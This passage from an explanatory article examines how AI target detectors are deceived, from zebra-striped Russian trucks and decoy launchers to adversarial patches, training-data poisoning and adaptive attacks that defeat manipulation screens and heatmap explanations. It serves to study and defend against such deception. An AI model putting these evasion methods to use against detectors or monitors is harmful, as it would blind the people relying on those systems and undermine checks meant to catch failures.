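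The paint resembles the dazzle camouflage that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 to make it hard for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's speed and heading. Russian military bloggers said the truck paint was meant to confuse the guidance of Ukrainian drones, particularly the American-made Hornet, which strikes supply vehicles far behind the front. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps told TWZ, in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that software on these drones can recognize types of target and guide the final approach. He said it could do this without an operator, but his unit requires a person to decide whether to strike.

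For *Zebra Trucks*, a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty report, Chapple asked specialists about the paint, and they thought it might work but not for long. One of them was Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin. In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), an account by his laboratory, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, he says the stripes push the vehicles out of distribution, meaning they no longer look like the images in the model's training data. He expected any one pattern to work only briefly. Ukrainian developers would retrain the model on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, the Russians would change the pattern, and the cycle would repeat. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy gave a similar explanation of why the stripes might confuse a model, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse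 Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). Russian vehicles tend to share camouflage schemes and markings, so a model learns those along with the vehicle's shape.

An out-of-distribution target makes an error more likely but not certain. A striped truck still has a truck's outline, wheels and shadow, so a detector that relied mostly on those might find it as easily as before, but one that relied on dark green paint might not. The specialists reasoned from how such models generally work and reported no test of the Hornet's software.

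In 2023 Russia laid car tires across the wings of parked bombers. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, said that many computer vision models had difficulty recognizing a plane with tires on its wings. She gave this as a general example and offered no figures.

Some Russian commentators doubted the stripes from the start. According to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), the Telegram channel Two Majors joked that they would help only a KamAZ driving in a herd of zebras. The channel had shown the trucks to general-purpose AI systems, which recognized both the truck and the camouflage. That test is weak evidence of whether a small model on a cheap drone would recognize a moving truck from the air.

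A stronger objection is that stripes would offer very little protection if the drones mainly use thermal cameras, which pick up the heat of an engine. The researcher Branka Marijan makes this point in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 article. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, adds that this could change if the paint reduced the heat signature or came with thermal camouflage.

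Ukrainian commanders said the paint made no difference. On June 3, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, promised on television, "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as." United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports the remark without any figures. He made it within about a week of the first photographs, so it was more a prediction than a report of results.

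Six weeks later, *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) quoted a Hornet operator near Pokrovsk, call sign Malina, who said that his crew welcomed the painting and that the Russians should keep doing it. When asked, in effect, whether Russian countermeasures work, he pointed to his crew's strike statistics. An operator whose software was struggling with the stripes would have good reason to say the same thing, so the remark has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

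The strike statistics do not show whether the paint fooled the software either. They count only trucks that a drone found and hit, so they leave out any truck that the software overlooked. The unit's deputy commander also credits its success to better tactics, more experienced crews and closer work with intelligence, any of which could have hidden a modest effect of the paint. In the attacks that Okunev describes, the operator confirms the target and places a cursor on it before the software locks on. If a person spotted the striped truck, we cannot tell from the hit whether the software would have found it.

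A useful test would compare how often the software picks out striped and plain trucks on the same roads, with the same camera and in similar light. Ukrainian units probably have the video to do this, but neither Okunev nor the accounts from June report such a comparison. The paint probably did little to slow the strikes, since people were watching the video and stripes make a truck easier for them to spot. Its effect on automatic search without a person watching is unknown.

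### Discovery takes longer than retraining

The specialists' prediction about the trucks describes a cycle. The target changes its appearance and the detector's performance drops, at first without the defender knowing. Someone then learns the truth about enough cases to notice, collects and labels examples, retrains the model, tests it and sends it to the units. Eventually the target's side realizes that its trick no longer works and tries another.

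Suppose the opponent introduces a new trick every 90 days, and retraining fully restores the detector's accuracy. The detector is then out of date for a share of the time equal to (days to discover the trick + days to retrain) ÷ 90. The figures below are again invented.

| Days to discovery | Days to retrain | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 17% |
| 75 | 10 | 94% |
| 75 | 1 | 84% |
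| 37.5 | 10 | 53% |

When discovery takes 75 days, cutting retraining from ten days to one barely helps, but halving discovery time removes almost half of the problem. If discovery takes longer than 90 days, the detector never catches up, however fast the retraining. Ninety days is a reasonable guess for how often an enemy adapts in a war. The Azov officer told TWZ that everything from navigation to control systems can change within three months, though he was talking about drones and jamming, not camouflage.

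Decoys also do more damage per day before analysts discover them than after, because analysts still trust the detector's reports as much as they did before the enemy adapted. Once they know about the decoys, they can discount those reports or rely on another sensor while engineers work on a fix.

It was easy to learn that the stripes on the trucks existed, because Russian bloggers published photographs of them. A missile brigade in peacetime is unlikely to reveal such a change, so the analysts watching it have to find the change in their own results.

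In the invented example, an analyst who checked all 28 reports would expect to find about 18 real launchers but would find only 11. A shortfall that large would happen by chance less than once in a hundred searches, so checking every report would expose the decoys. But checking each report requires a second source, such as a radar image or an intercepted message.

Missed launchers are harder to discover. Nine are now among 972 unreported sites. If the analyst inspected 100 of those sites at random and never made a mistake, he would still have about a 38 percent chance of finding no launcher. In practice he would do worse, because the brigade has hidden eight of the nine. A falling hit rate can therefore go unnoticed far longer than falling precision. This leaves open whether the detector's own confidence scores would drop and reveal the change.

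Retraining also has difficulties. After retraining, RAND's radar detector recovered almost completely from reflectors, but its trainers already had the labeled examples. Newdick notes that developers can train models quickly in a simulated environment, which would avoid the wait for thousands of photographs of striped trucks. He also thinks it is unclear how they would cope with an endless supply of new patterns. Moore had warned that programmers could spend an inordinate amount of time on such work and gain very little once another pattern appeared.

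Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on the stripes may start flagging a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Newdick, by contrast, suggests teaching drones to hunt for stripes because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. That would work until the Russians started painting stripes on wrecks and plywood, which would easily cause false alarms in a detector that had learned to treat stripes as proof of a truck.

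The side that hides also has trouble learning what works. Russian truck drivers cannot see what the drone's software reported, so they learn whether their paint works mainly from which trucks burn. One of the bloggers who doubted the stripes said that only combat experience would show whether they worked. A brigade hiding from satellites gets even less feedback, since nothing happens to a launcher when a foreign detector finds it. This lack of feedback slows adaptation on both sides and gives each a reason to find out what the other knows and to keep quiet about its own successes.

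### Chinese writing on deceiving AI

Chinese military writers treat an opponent's AI as a target in its own right. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), published in Defense One, surveys this "counter-AI warfare". It reports that in May 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, divided such warfare into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and argued for attacking all three at once.

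Attacks on data come closest to the launcher example. They include coatings and emitters that give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of a different one, and even imitate its engine vibration. An imitation that convincing would defeat the usual remedy of checking one sensor against another. Another proposed attack is to slip corrupted examples into an opponent's data. If those examples reached the training set, the opponent would help damage his own detector each time he retrained it. Geist and Blumenthal had expected deceivers to corrupt what the defender learns in much this way.

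Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and unexpected maneuvers to exploit patterns that a model favors. Attacks on computing power range from striking data centers to flooding the area with electromagnetic noise, so that the opponent's computers waste capacity processing clutter. A *People's Daily* article of January 1, 2026, which Chinascope summarizes in English, also lists AI-generated decoys among the countermeasures in electronic warfare.

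The army also practices against decoys. During a night exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert, the force playing the enemy fired at decoy guns and imitated unit signatures when it appeared to be destroying the other side's artillery, and this gave away its own positions. It had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the exercise controllers stopped the action. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 Chinese study described a method for unmanned underwater vehicles to recognize and ignore acoustic decoys.

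*PLA Daily* also warned, in April 2025, that China's own commanders could become dependent on AI. It recommended deception scenarios in which officers practice overruling bad advice from an AI system.

This is stronger evidence of intent than of ability. Singer and Graham report the Chinese publications at second hand, and the story from Zhurihe rests on the winning commander's explanation after a staged exercise. That account includes no figures for how often the targeting software mistook a decoy for a gun or how many of the errors were human. But Chinese companies sell some of the equipment. One advertises full-scale inflatable decoys of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, which would remove one of the clues a patient observer uses to recognize a dummy.

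An analyst watching such an army should expect a detector's past results to soon stop predicting its performance, even before anyone catches a particular decoy. He should also expect the detector to fail at a bad time, because an opponent with a working trick may save it for a crisis. Using it in peacetime would give the defender a chance to discover it and retrain the detector. Years of steady results are therefore compatible with a sudden failure in a crisis.

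### What the record is still good for

A detector's record is still good evidence of how it will perform against targets that have not adapted. Some targets, such as dry docks and runways, cannot be disguised or moved quickly. Others belong to people who do not know that anyone is searching or who lack the money to respond. Even for those with the money, concealment has drawbacks. A launcher deep inside a tunnel is hard to find, but it takes longer to bring out and fire.

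The value of a detector's record therefore depends on when it was compiled and what the opponent knew at the time. If the test images predate public knowledge of the detector, the record covers only targets that were not hiding from it in particular. The record is stronger evidence if the detector's results have held up for two years since it became public, on cases where someone independently established the truth. If the only confirmation comes from analysts who looked at the same images, the record may include good decoys counted as successes.

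Tests against active opponents reveal more. Singer and Graham want American forces to include real and fake targets in every major exercise. The value of such a test depends on the people playing the enemy, who need roughly a real opponent's knowledge of the detector, comparable equipment, and the chance to see their results and try again. A single round tests the detector only against their first idea. Several rounds, with the detector retrained in between, would show how far performance falls each time, how long the defenders take to notice, and how much of the loss they recover.

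Such results are still an imperfect guide to how the detector will perform against a real opponent. If the exercise team fools the detector with ten inflatable launchers, it has found a weakness that others could exploit, but a failure shows only that this team did not find one with its budget and a few weeks to prepare.

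## Whether a deceived detector gives any warning

An error is a silent failure if it produces no alert, drop in confidence or other visible sign. Analysts watching a target that adapts need such a sign, because without one they may take months to discover a new trick. The table shows how each possible warning should in principle respond to a good dummy launcher, a real launcher in a shed, a printed adversarial pattern, and an image that an intruder altered after the satellite took it.

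| Possible warning | Good decoy | Launcher in a shed | Printed pattern | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence score | No | No score at all | Only below the reporting threshold | The attacker can prevent it |
| Out-of-distribution test | No | No | Often | Sometimes |
| Screen for manipulated images | No | No | Sometimes | Often, if the method is familiar |
| Models disagree | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
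| Image sizes or video frames disagree | Rarely | No | Often | Sometimes |
| Sensors disagree | If it lacks the right echo, heat or radio traffic | If another sensor picks up a trace | Usually | Usually |
| Number of reports changes | Rises | Falls | Falls | Either |

The decoy and the shed need no knowledge of the detector, and they set off the fewest warnings.

### Why a wrong answer can score 0.97

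A network adds up the evidence for each class into an internal total, and its last step converts the totals into numbers between 0 and 1. With two classes, launcher and no launcher, a common formula is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m)),

where *m* is the margin by which the launcher total exceeds the other one. A margin of 3.5 gives a score of 0.97, and a margin of 7 gives 0.999. The formula has no term for how closely the object resembles anything in the training images. A plywood tube of the right length adds to the launcher total just as a steel one does. Nothing about the plywood need add to the other total, because the network never had to tell plywood from steel.

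A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that work in unfamiliar conditions, calibration often breaks when conditions change, and scores can become too high or too low. Calibration isn't guaranteed even in familiar conditions. In an example from *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), an image classifier's scores were too close to 0 and 1, and the researchers had to move them toward the middle to match the outcomes.

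Correcting a detector's scores to match test results works only if the mix of cases stays the same as in testing. Suppose that in testing, 97 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.97 were launchers. An enemy brigade then sets out two decoys for every launcher, good enough to get the same score. For every 97 launchers there are now 194 decoys and the original 3 errors, so the detector still gives these detections a score of 0.97 even though only 33 percent of them are launchers.

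Engineers could recalibrate the scores if they had fresh outcomes to compare them with. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that this is difficult without labeled examples from the new conditions, and that standard methods assume the conditions have not changed. Monitoring calibration over time also requires outcomes, which are scarce in peacetime.

Recalibration also doesn't help with targets that a detector misses, because accurate scores for the objects it found don't reveal the ones it missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that erred mostly by missing objects at its chosen threshold when tested on street images from a different collection. In another of the paper's experiments, recalibration improved a detector's scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

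A detector that misses hidden targets may still score them above their surroundings, but below the threshold for reporting them. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested printed-style patterns on car roofs, as the Australian team had done, using a fixed camera above a side street. A pattern computed against their retrained detector cut its average confidence in the cars from 0.96 to 0.14, far below the usual threshold of 0.5. Average precision, which depends on how detections rank and not on any one threshold, fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. The cars therefore still outscored almost everything else in the scene, and a much lower threshold would have recovered most of them. But the test had only 63 images of one street. In a search of 90,000 square kilometers, a threshold that low would probably produce far more false alarms than anyone could review.

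An attacker who can alter the image file has more control over the score. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used a method that lets the attacker set the margin by which the wrong class must outscore the others. A larger margin makes the error more confident, so a rule that sends low-scoring results to a person would not catch it.

### A target recognition program that was right a quarter of the time

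The best-known military case of misplaced confidence involves an experimental US Air Force target recognition program. In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported remarks about the program by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. At first, the program worked with a sensor that viewed its target, a single surface-to-surface missile, at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

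The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles had changed, but nobody was trying to deceive the program. Simpson blamed the training data. Defense One mentions false data only as a further danger.

The figures are also less precise than the headline suggests. They could mean that the scores averaged 0.9 or nine answers in ten had a high score. The article does not give the number of trials or say how many of the errors were misses. Still, the case shows that a large, accidental change can ruin a detector's accuracy without lowering its confidence much. An opponent who changes how his missiles look may get the same result without knowing anything about the software.

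The people running the test could have predicted trouble without looking inside the model, because they knew it was trained on oblique views and would be tested on vertical ones. A record of the training data would have been a better warning than the score.

### Tests for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution test is meant to detect automatically when an image differs from those the detector was trained on. Some tests use the detector's uncertainty and flag images for which no class scores clearly higher than the others. Others measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation.

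*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither uncertainty nor feature distance is the same as unfamiliarity. A familiar launcher half under a tree can be hard to classify, so an uncertainty test may flag it. A strange object with a long tube can get a confident score, so the same test will not flag it. Distance can also mislead, because a network mainly keeps the features that separate its own classes. If the difference between wood and steel didn't matter during training, the network may place a wooden dummy right beside the real launchers. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on unusual examples did not remove the mismatch. Methods that instead model which images are likely also have fundamental limitations.

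Even a perfect test of unfamiliarity would catch only some deceptions. It should flag the first striped trucks, a launcher under a new kind of net, or a large computed pattern. It should also flag the first snow of the winter and images from a new satellite, though neither is a deception. It should not flag an ordinary shed with a launcher inside, or a real launcher that the brigade has driven into the open as bait. A decoy maker tries to make something that looks like the launchers in the training images, so the test is less likely to flag a good decoy than a crude one.

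A poor decoy is more likely to be caught. If the wheels are the wrong size or the shadow is too short, a test that retains those details could flag the decoy even when its launcher score stays high. The test is therefore worth running on reports, as long as analysts do not treat an unflagged launcher as verified.

### Screens for manipulated images

Some researchers train a second model to recognize manipulation. The most relevant recent comparison is *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (2026), by Zaveri and Maiya of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. They trained 20 model architectures, including some that other developers had pretrained on satellite images and some that process language as well as images. Each had to distinguish authentic images from those with AI-generated manipulations,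 adversarial patches or subtle changes to pixel values.

The models had most trouble telling authentic images from those with subtle pixel changes. They separated the generated manipulations and the patches more easily when the test images resembled the training images. They did worse on unseen variants of a manipulation and on images from outside sources. Zaveri and Maiya conclude that a model that does well on such a benchmark may not screen images reliably in practice.

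The benchmark also contains equal numbers of altered and authentic images, whereas altered satellite images are presumably rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of altered images and wrongly flags 5 percent of authentic ones. If half of the images are altered, 95 percent of its flags are correct, but if only one in a thousand is altered, fewer than 2 percent of its flags are correct.

The missile brigade can change only the scene, so the subtle pixel changes that gave the models the most trouble matter least in its case. They matter more to a service that buys images from companies or receives them from partners.

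Most of this work is about altered images. *GDD* (2026), for example, is a new dataset for recognizing faked satellite images and locating the changed regions. But a satellite image of a plywood decoy is unaltered, so a perfect forgery detector should pass it as authentic. The same is true of an image of a printed pattern. A screening tool can find the pattern only by recognizing it as something odd in the scene.

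Patterns meant to fool a detector are often easy to recognize. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, an earlier study by Van Etten for In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, found that patches could fool detectors of ships, cars and aircraft but were easy to uncover. Patterns that a screen's developers did not anticipate are harder to catch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, by Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), tested 11 defenses against 94 types of patch, using photographs of pedestrians. Average precision for people with patches was 31 percent without a defense and about 76 percent with each of the three best defenses. But one patch finder, SAC, almost completely failed to locate patches that looked like natural pictures, and the areas it marked overlapped with them by less than 2 percent.

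Those natural-looking patches were also much weaker. Without any defense, the detectors kept an average precision of 71 to 73 percent against them, compared with 34 to 44 percent against three gaudier types. RAND's audio experiment showed a similar trade-off. Zhang and colleagues could separate most of the crudely altered voice recordings from ordinary ones with a simple statistical plot. The faint computed noise was much harder to separate, but it had also been less effective than most of the cruder methods. A hider may often have to accept a weaker effect to avoid notice.

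Broader training helps some defenses much more than others. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, its average precision against one type of patch missing from that collection rose from 4 to 71 percent. For another defense, it rose only from 18 to 22 percent. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) also reports that defenses remain vulnerable to unfamiliar patches, and attributes the field's limited progress to a shortage of patch data.

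Screening also takes time. PAD, one of the three best defenses, took about 30 seconds per image. At that speed, one computer could screen the 354 candidate missile sites from the Chinese search in about three hours, but would need almost 19 years for all 19.7 million image chips. Screening only the sites the detector reports is therefore much more practical, but it would miss any launcher that a pattern had hidden from the detector.

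### When the opponent also attacks the warning

A warning test is a calculation on the image, so an attacker who knows about the test can look for a change to the image that fools the detector and also passes the test. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

Carlini and Wagner examined ten tests for manipulated images and defeated all of them. One test added an extra class, "manipulated", to a network that read handwritten digits. It caught 98.5 percent of altered images when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took it into account, the attack succeeded every time, with changes to the image that were only about 10 percent larger on average. On small color photographs, even when the attacker ignored the test, the same approach could catch 70 percent of altered images only by also flagging 40 percent of unaltered ones.

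Later researchers began testing their defenses against adaptive attacks before publishing, but these tests were often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defenses that had already undergone such tests. No single method worked on all thirteen, so they adapted the attack to each defense by hand. A defense that survives a standard set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who takes the time to tailor an attack to it.

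*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gave a mathematical reason for the failures. Suppose a system either correctly labels or rejects every image changed by up to a distance *d*. One could use it to build a classifier that correctly labels every image changed by up to *d*/2. When the system rejects such an image, the classifier searches within *d*/2 of it for one that the system accepts. The search always succeeds because the system accepts the unchanged original, which is within that range. Any image it finds is within *d* of the original, so the system's label for that image must be correct.

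The search would take far too long to be practical, but the proof still helps in judging claims that a detector can tell when it is being deceived. Researchers have struggled for years to build classifiers that withstand small changes to an image, so anyone who claims to detect such changes reliably is implicitly claiming a breakthrough in building those classifiers. Tramèr checked 14 published tests and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The proof concerns changes that leave the right answer the same, so it does not apply to decoys, which are different objects with different right answers.

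*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the history of defenses and concludes that none yet combines practical robustness, guarantees and scalability. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that a test that reads a network's internal representation depends on that particular network, so replacing the network can break the test. A defender who changes detectors to keep up with new camouflage may therefore have to rebuild the warning system each time.

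Zheng and colleagues found that one defense, PAD, remained largely effective against an adaptive attack, while another, SAC, failed easily. They attribute PAD's resistance to its complexity, which makes it hard for an attacker to calculate which changes would help. That is a weak reason for confidence, because seven earlier defenses also relied on obstructing this calculation and attackers found ways around all of them, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*.

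Wang and colleagues' results on overhead images are less favorable to PAD. In one example, a version of PAD found and covered only one of two roof patches, and the detector still missed the car under the covered patch. With every defense except their own, average confidence fell to between 0.31 and 0.48 for a pattern computed against the original detector, and to between 0.14 and 0.30 for one computed against the retrained detector. The second pattern did not take PAD into account, so an attacker who targeted PAD directly might do even better.

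Wang and colleagues' method, ARMOR, makes a detector harder to fool but gives no warning when it is fooled. During part of the training, it blacks out everything except the cars and puts random patches on the cars' roofs. The detector's average confidence stayed at 0.62 when the researchers computed a pattern against it. Variations on the attack lowered this to 0.48, still better than the alternatives but just under the usual threshold. With real printed patterns it was 0.75, though the researchers had computed those for the original detector. This is progress against one kind of hiding, and blacking out the background should also stop a detector from relying on the concrete under a launcher, but the method would not help against a tarpaulin.

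Most of these attackers knew far more than a missile brigade would. A brigade cannot run a foreign service's detector or see which of its warning tests were triggered, so a secret test for computed patterns is worth having. But the brigade can get past a test for unfamiliar images without that knowledge, by making its decoys look more ordinary.

### Disagreement between models, sizes and frames

Running several models helps when they make different mistakes. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a pattern computed for a large detector cut the retrained large detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.36. The average confidence of a much smaller retrained detector fell only from 0.66 to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the small detector would often have reported a car that the large one missed, and an analyst could have examined the disagreement.

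Models that learned from the same images may also make the same mistakes. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose answers the software combines, on 3D detection of objects around a car. Both the ensemble and the single network were overconfident. Agreement among models is even less informative about a decoy, since every model has learned what a launcher looks like and the decoy looks like one.

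Resizing an image is an easy way to test for printed patterns, which often stop fooling detectors when they appear larger or smaller. Zhang and colleagues recommend running detectors at several sizes and sending contradictory results to a person, because they expected a pattern to fail at one size or another. They did not build the combined system. The test would miss a decoy launcher, since it would look like a launcher at every size.

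Video offers a similar test, because a target that the detector repeatedly finds and loses should be checked again. But software can discard that evidence, as Zhang and colleagues show with an accident that involved no deception. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and deleted the record of her movement, which it needed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software had no rule for acting on the repeated changes, although they clearly signaled trouble.

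### Camera, radar and radio

Zhang and colleagues put more trust in combining different kinds of sensor. They imagine a system that searches for a valuable target with optical images, radar images and intercepted signals. A printed pattern that fools the camera has no effect on the radar or the radio receiver, so the opponent would need a separate trick for each.

The Uber car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and according to the RAND analysis two of the three failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. A majority vote would therefore have been wrong. It can be wrong about a launcher in the same way. In this invented example, each sensor detects 80 percent of uncovered, transmitting launchers and falsely reports one at 1 percent of empty sites, and the sensors' errors are independent. The brigade can hide a launcher under a net that blocks only the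 camera and switch off its radio, or set out a dummy that looks like a launcher to the camera and radar but does not transmit. The table shows how often the system would report each one.

| Sensors needed for a report | Uncovered launcher | Launcher under a net, radio off | Silent dummy | Empty site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 80% | 96% | 3% |
| Two of three | 90% | 0% | 64% | 0.03% |
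| All three | 51% | 0% | 0% | 0.0001% |

A majority vote of the three sensors finds 90 percent of the uncovered launchers in ordinary testing, with almost no false alarms. But it misses every launcher under a net and reports most of the dummies. Requiring all three sensors to agree rejects the dummies but also misses half of the uncovered launchers.

When sensors disagree, it would be better to keep the disagreement on record than to settle it by majority vote. A radar detection with nothing in the photograph suggests an object under a net. A vehicle that both imaging sensors detect but that never transmits could be a dummy or a real vehicle with a disciplined crew, and the analyst can look for tracks or a fuel truck to help tell which. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps a continuous record of each object and adds new detections to it even when the sensors disagree about what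 the object is. They base this on the Uber case and general reasoning, and did not test combined sensors against a deception. Sensors can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as a launcher driving away between the photograph and the radar pass.

Sensors that record different activities are hard to fool together, even if no single one is hard to fool alone. A working launcher unit talks on the radio, receives fuel, wears tracks into the ground and changes its guards. Imitating all of that for months requires people and vehicles that the brigade may need elsewhere, and every part has to match the rest.

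Deceiving a second sensor takes little extra effort when one object produces all the signals. A full-size sheet-metal dummy reflects both light and radar, so the camera and the radar will agree about it. A heater could imitate the warmth of an engine. A retired launcher would work even better because its shape, metal and wheels are real. In such cases, the second sensor mostly confirms that a launcher-shaped metal object is there, which was not in doubt. Agreement between the two sensors is therefore weak evidence against a good decoy, although it is strong evidence against a printed pattern or an altered photograph.

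Hiding can also defeat every sensor at once. If a launcher is deep in a tunnel with its radio off, the camera, the radar and the receiver all miss it, so there are no conflicting readings to warn analysts.

### Targets that never appear in a report

The number of reports can reveal a sudden change even when all the individual scores look normal. But if the brigade hides launchers and adds decoys at the same time, the total can stay steady. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix for a deceived detector takes days to weeks, and that sending out a software update takes hours. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice the deception, which they say depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alerts.

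Those checks have to include places where the detector reported nothing. A false alarm gives the analyst a location and an image to investigate. If he orders a radar image and finds that the launcher is made of foam, he knows that the brigade is using decoys. But when the detector misses a launcher, he has no report to follow up. He could review every report correctly for years, and have an excellent record of confirmed reports, without learning that the brigade keeps half its launchers under nets.

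To find misses, an analyst needs cases identified without the detector. If an intercepted message places a launcher at a crossroads on Tuesday, he can check whether the detector reported it in Tuesday's image. A few dozen such cases would include some misses and give a rough hit rate. That rate would probably be too high, because a crew careless enough to transmit its position may also be careless with its camouflage nets.

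### How much of the problem is opacity

Suppose the service replaced its network with a written rule that reports any vehicle of a certain length with eight wheels and a tube on its back. Every analyst could read the rule and see which conditions a vehicle had met. The rule would still report a dummy with a tube and eight wheels and miss a launcher in a shed, with no warning in either case. Human interpreters can explain their reasoning, yet they took decades to recognize the Soviet bunkers outside Moscow.

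Detectors therefore fail without warning under these ordinary deceptions mainly because of the data. If a decoy produces the same sensor data as a launcher, no method of analysing that data can tell the two apart, even if analysts can inspect its reasoning.

Opacity does more harm when the detector relies on something that a person would not. An analyst who can read the detector's rule knows that a plywood decoy will satisfy it and can insist on a second source. If the detector is opaque, he may not know that it depends on the concrete pad, the paint or the angle of view, so he cannot guess which changes will make it fail, and he will take longer to find out why it did. Computed patterns exploit these weaknesses, though people usually see through them at once.

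Access to a model's internals has not been enough to solve this. The researchers who built the tests that Carlini and Wagner broke could inspect every number in their networks but could not find a dependable sign of manipulation. An analyst would need something more useful, such as a way to learn that a detection depended on the tube and not on the concrete. He could then ask how easily the brigade could fake a tube.

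## What an explanation shows when the scene has been manipulated

Suppose the software draws a saliency map for the launcher it reported in the wooded valley, and the bright area covers the missile tube and wheels but not the ground around them. The analyst seems to know what the 0.97 score depended on, but how much that should reassure him depends on how the software made the map.

### How Grad-CAM draws a heatmap

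Grad-CAM is one of the best-known methods. It works on networks that process an image in layers. By the last of these layers, the network has turned the image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each feature map has high values wherever the network found one particular visual feature that it learned in training. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, set out the calculation, which for a launcher would go as follows:

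1. Take the network's total for "launcher", before the last step turns it into a score.
2. For each feature map, calculate how much the total would rise if the map's values rose slightly. The average over the grid is that map's weight.
3. At each position in the grid, multiply every map's value by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative sums to zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image in color.

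In symbols, if *y* is the launcher total and *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of feature map *k* at position (*i*, *j*), then

weight *w*ₖ = average over all positions of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).

Here is an invented example with three features and three positions. Real feature maps rarely match words this neatly.

| Position | Tube (weight 2) | Concrete (weight 0.5) | Trees (weight −1) | Sum | Heat |
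|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Launch pad | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Forest | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

In the Grad-CAM map, the vehicle gets 75 percent of the heat and the pad gets 25 percent. The forest counted against the label "launcher", but it looks blank because Grad-CAM discards evidence against a label in its last step. A human interpreter would mention such evidence, for example that the vehicle could be a crane. Subramanya and colleagues also rescaled each map so that its values added up to one. A rescaled map shows how the evidence is spread over the image but not how much there is.

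The heatmap therefore shows where the network found features that raised the launcher total, whether or not those features belong to a real launcher.

Analysts may not be able to get a usable heatmap from a detector. Of the four detectors that Shrestha and colleagues considered in their study of roof decals, two did not expose the values that Grad-CAM needs to produce one. For the other two, the heatmaps highlighted areas away from the vehicle, whichever layer the team tried. They could not tell whether the detectors' structure or the researchers' choice of layer caused this, and they drew no conclusions from those maps. Most experiments on fooling heatmaps use simpler networks that give one label to a whole image.

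### Patterns, decoys and hidden launchers

Heatmaps can expose a crude adversarial pattern. Subramanya and colleagues pasted a patch into a corner of each of 50,000 photographs, away from the main object. The network almost always gave the wrong answer that the patch had been computed to produce. Each patch covered 8 percent of the image but accounted for 76 percent of the heatmap's total intensity. If a detector reported a launcher and the heatmap was brightest in a corner with nothing like a launcher in it, an analyst would know that something was wrong.

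That works when the pattern creates a false alarm, because the software draws the map for the class the network reported, and the pattern was the evidence for that class. A pattern that hides a launcher lowers the launcher total, so it should leave a dim area on a launcher heatmap rather than a bright one.

Shrestha and colleagues found this in simulated aerial scenes, using a model that labels every pixel. When they put a decal on a vehicle's roof, the heat for "vehicle" faded under the decal but did not move to it. Only 0 to 6 percent of the heat fell inside the decal's outline. They could see the fading because they had the same scene without the decal, which an analyst would not have.

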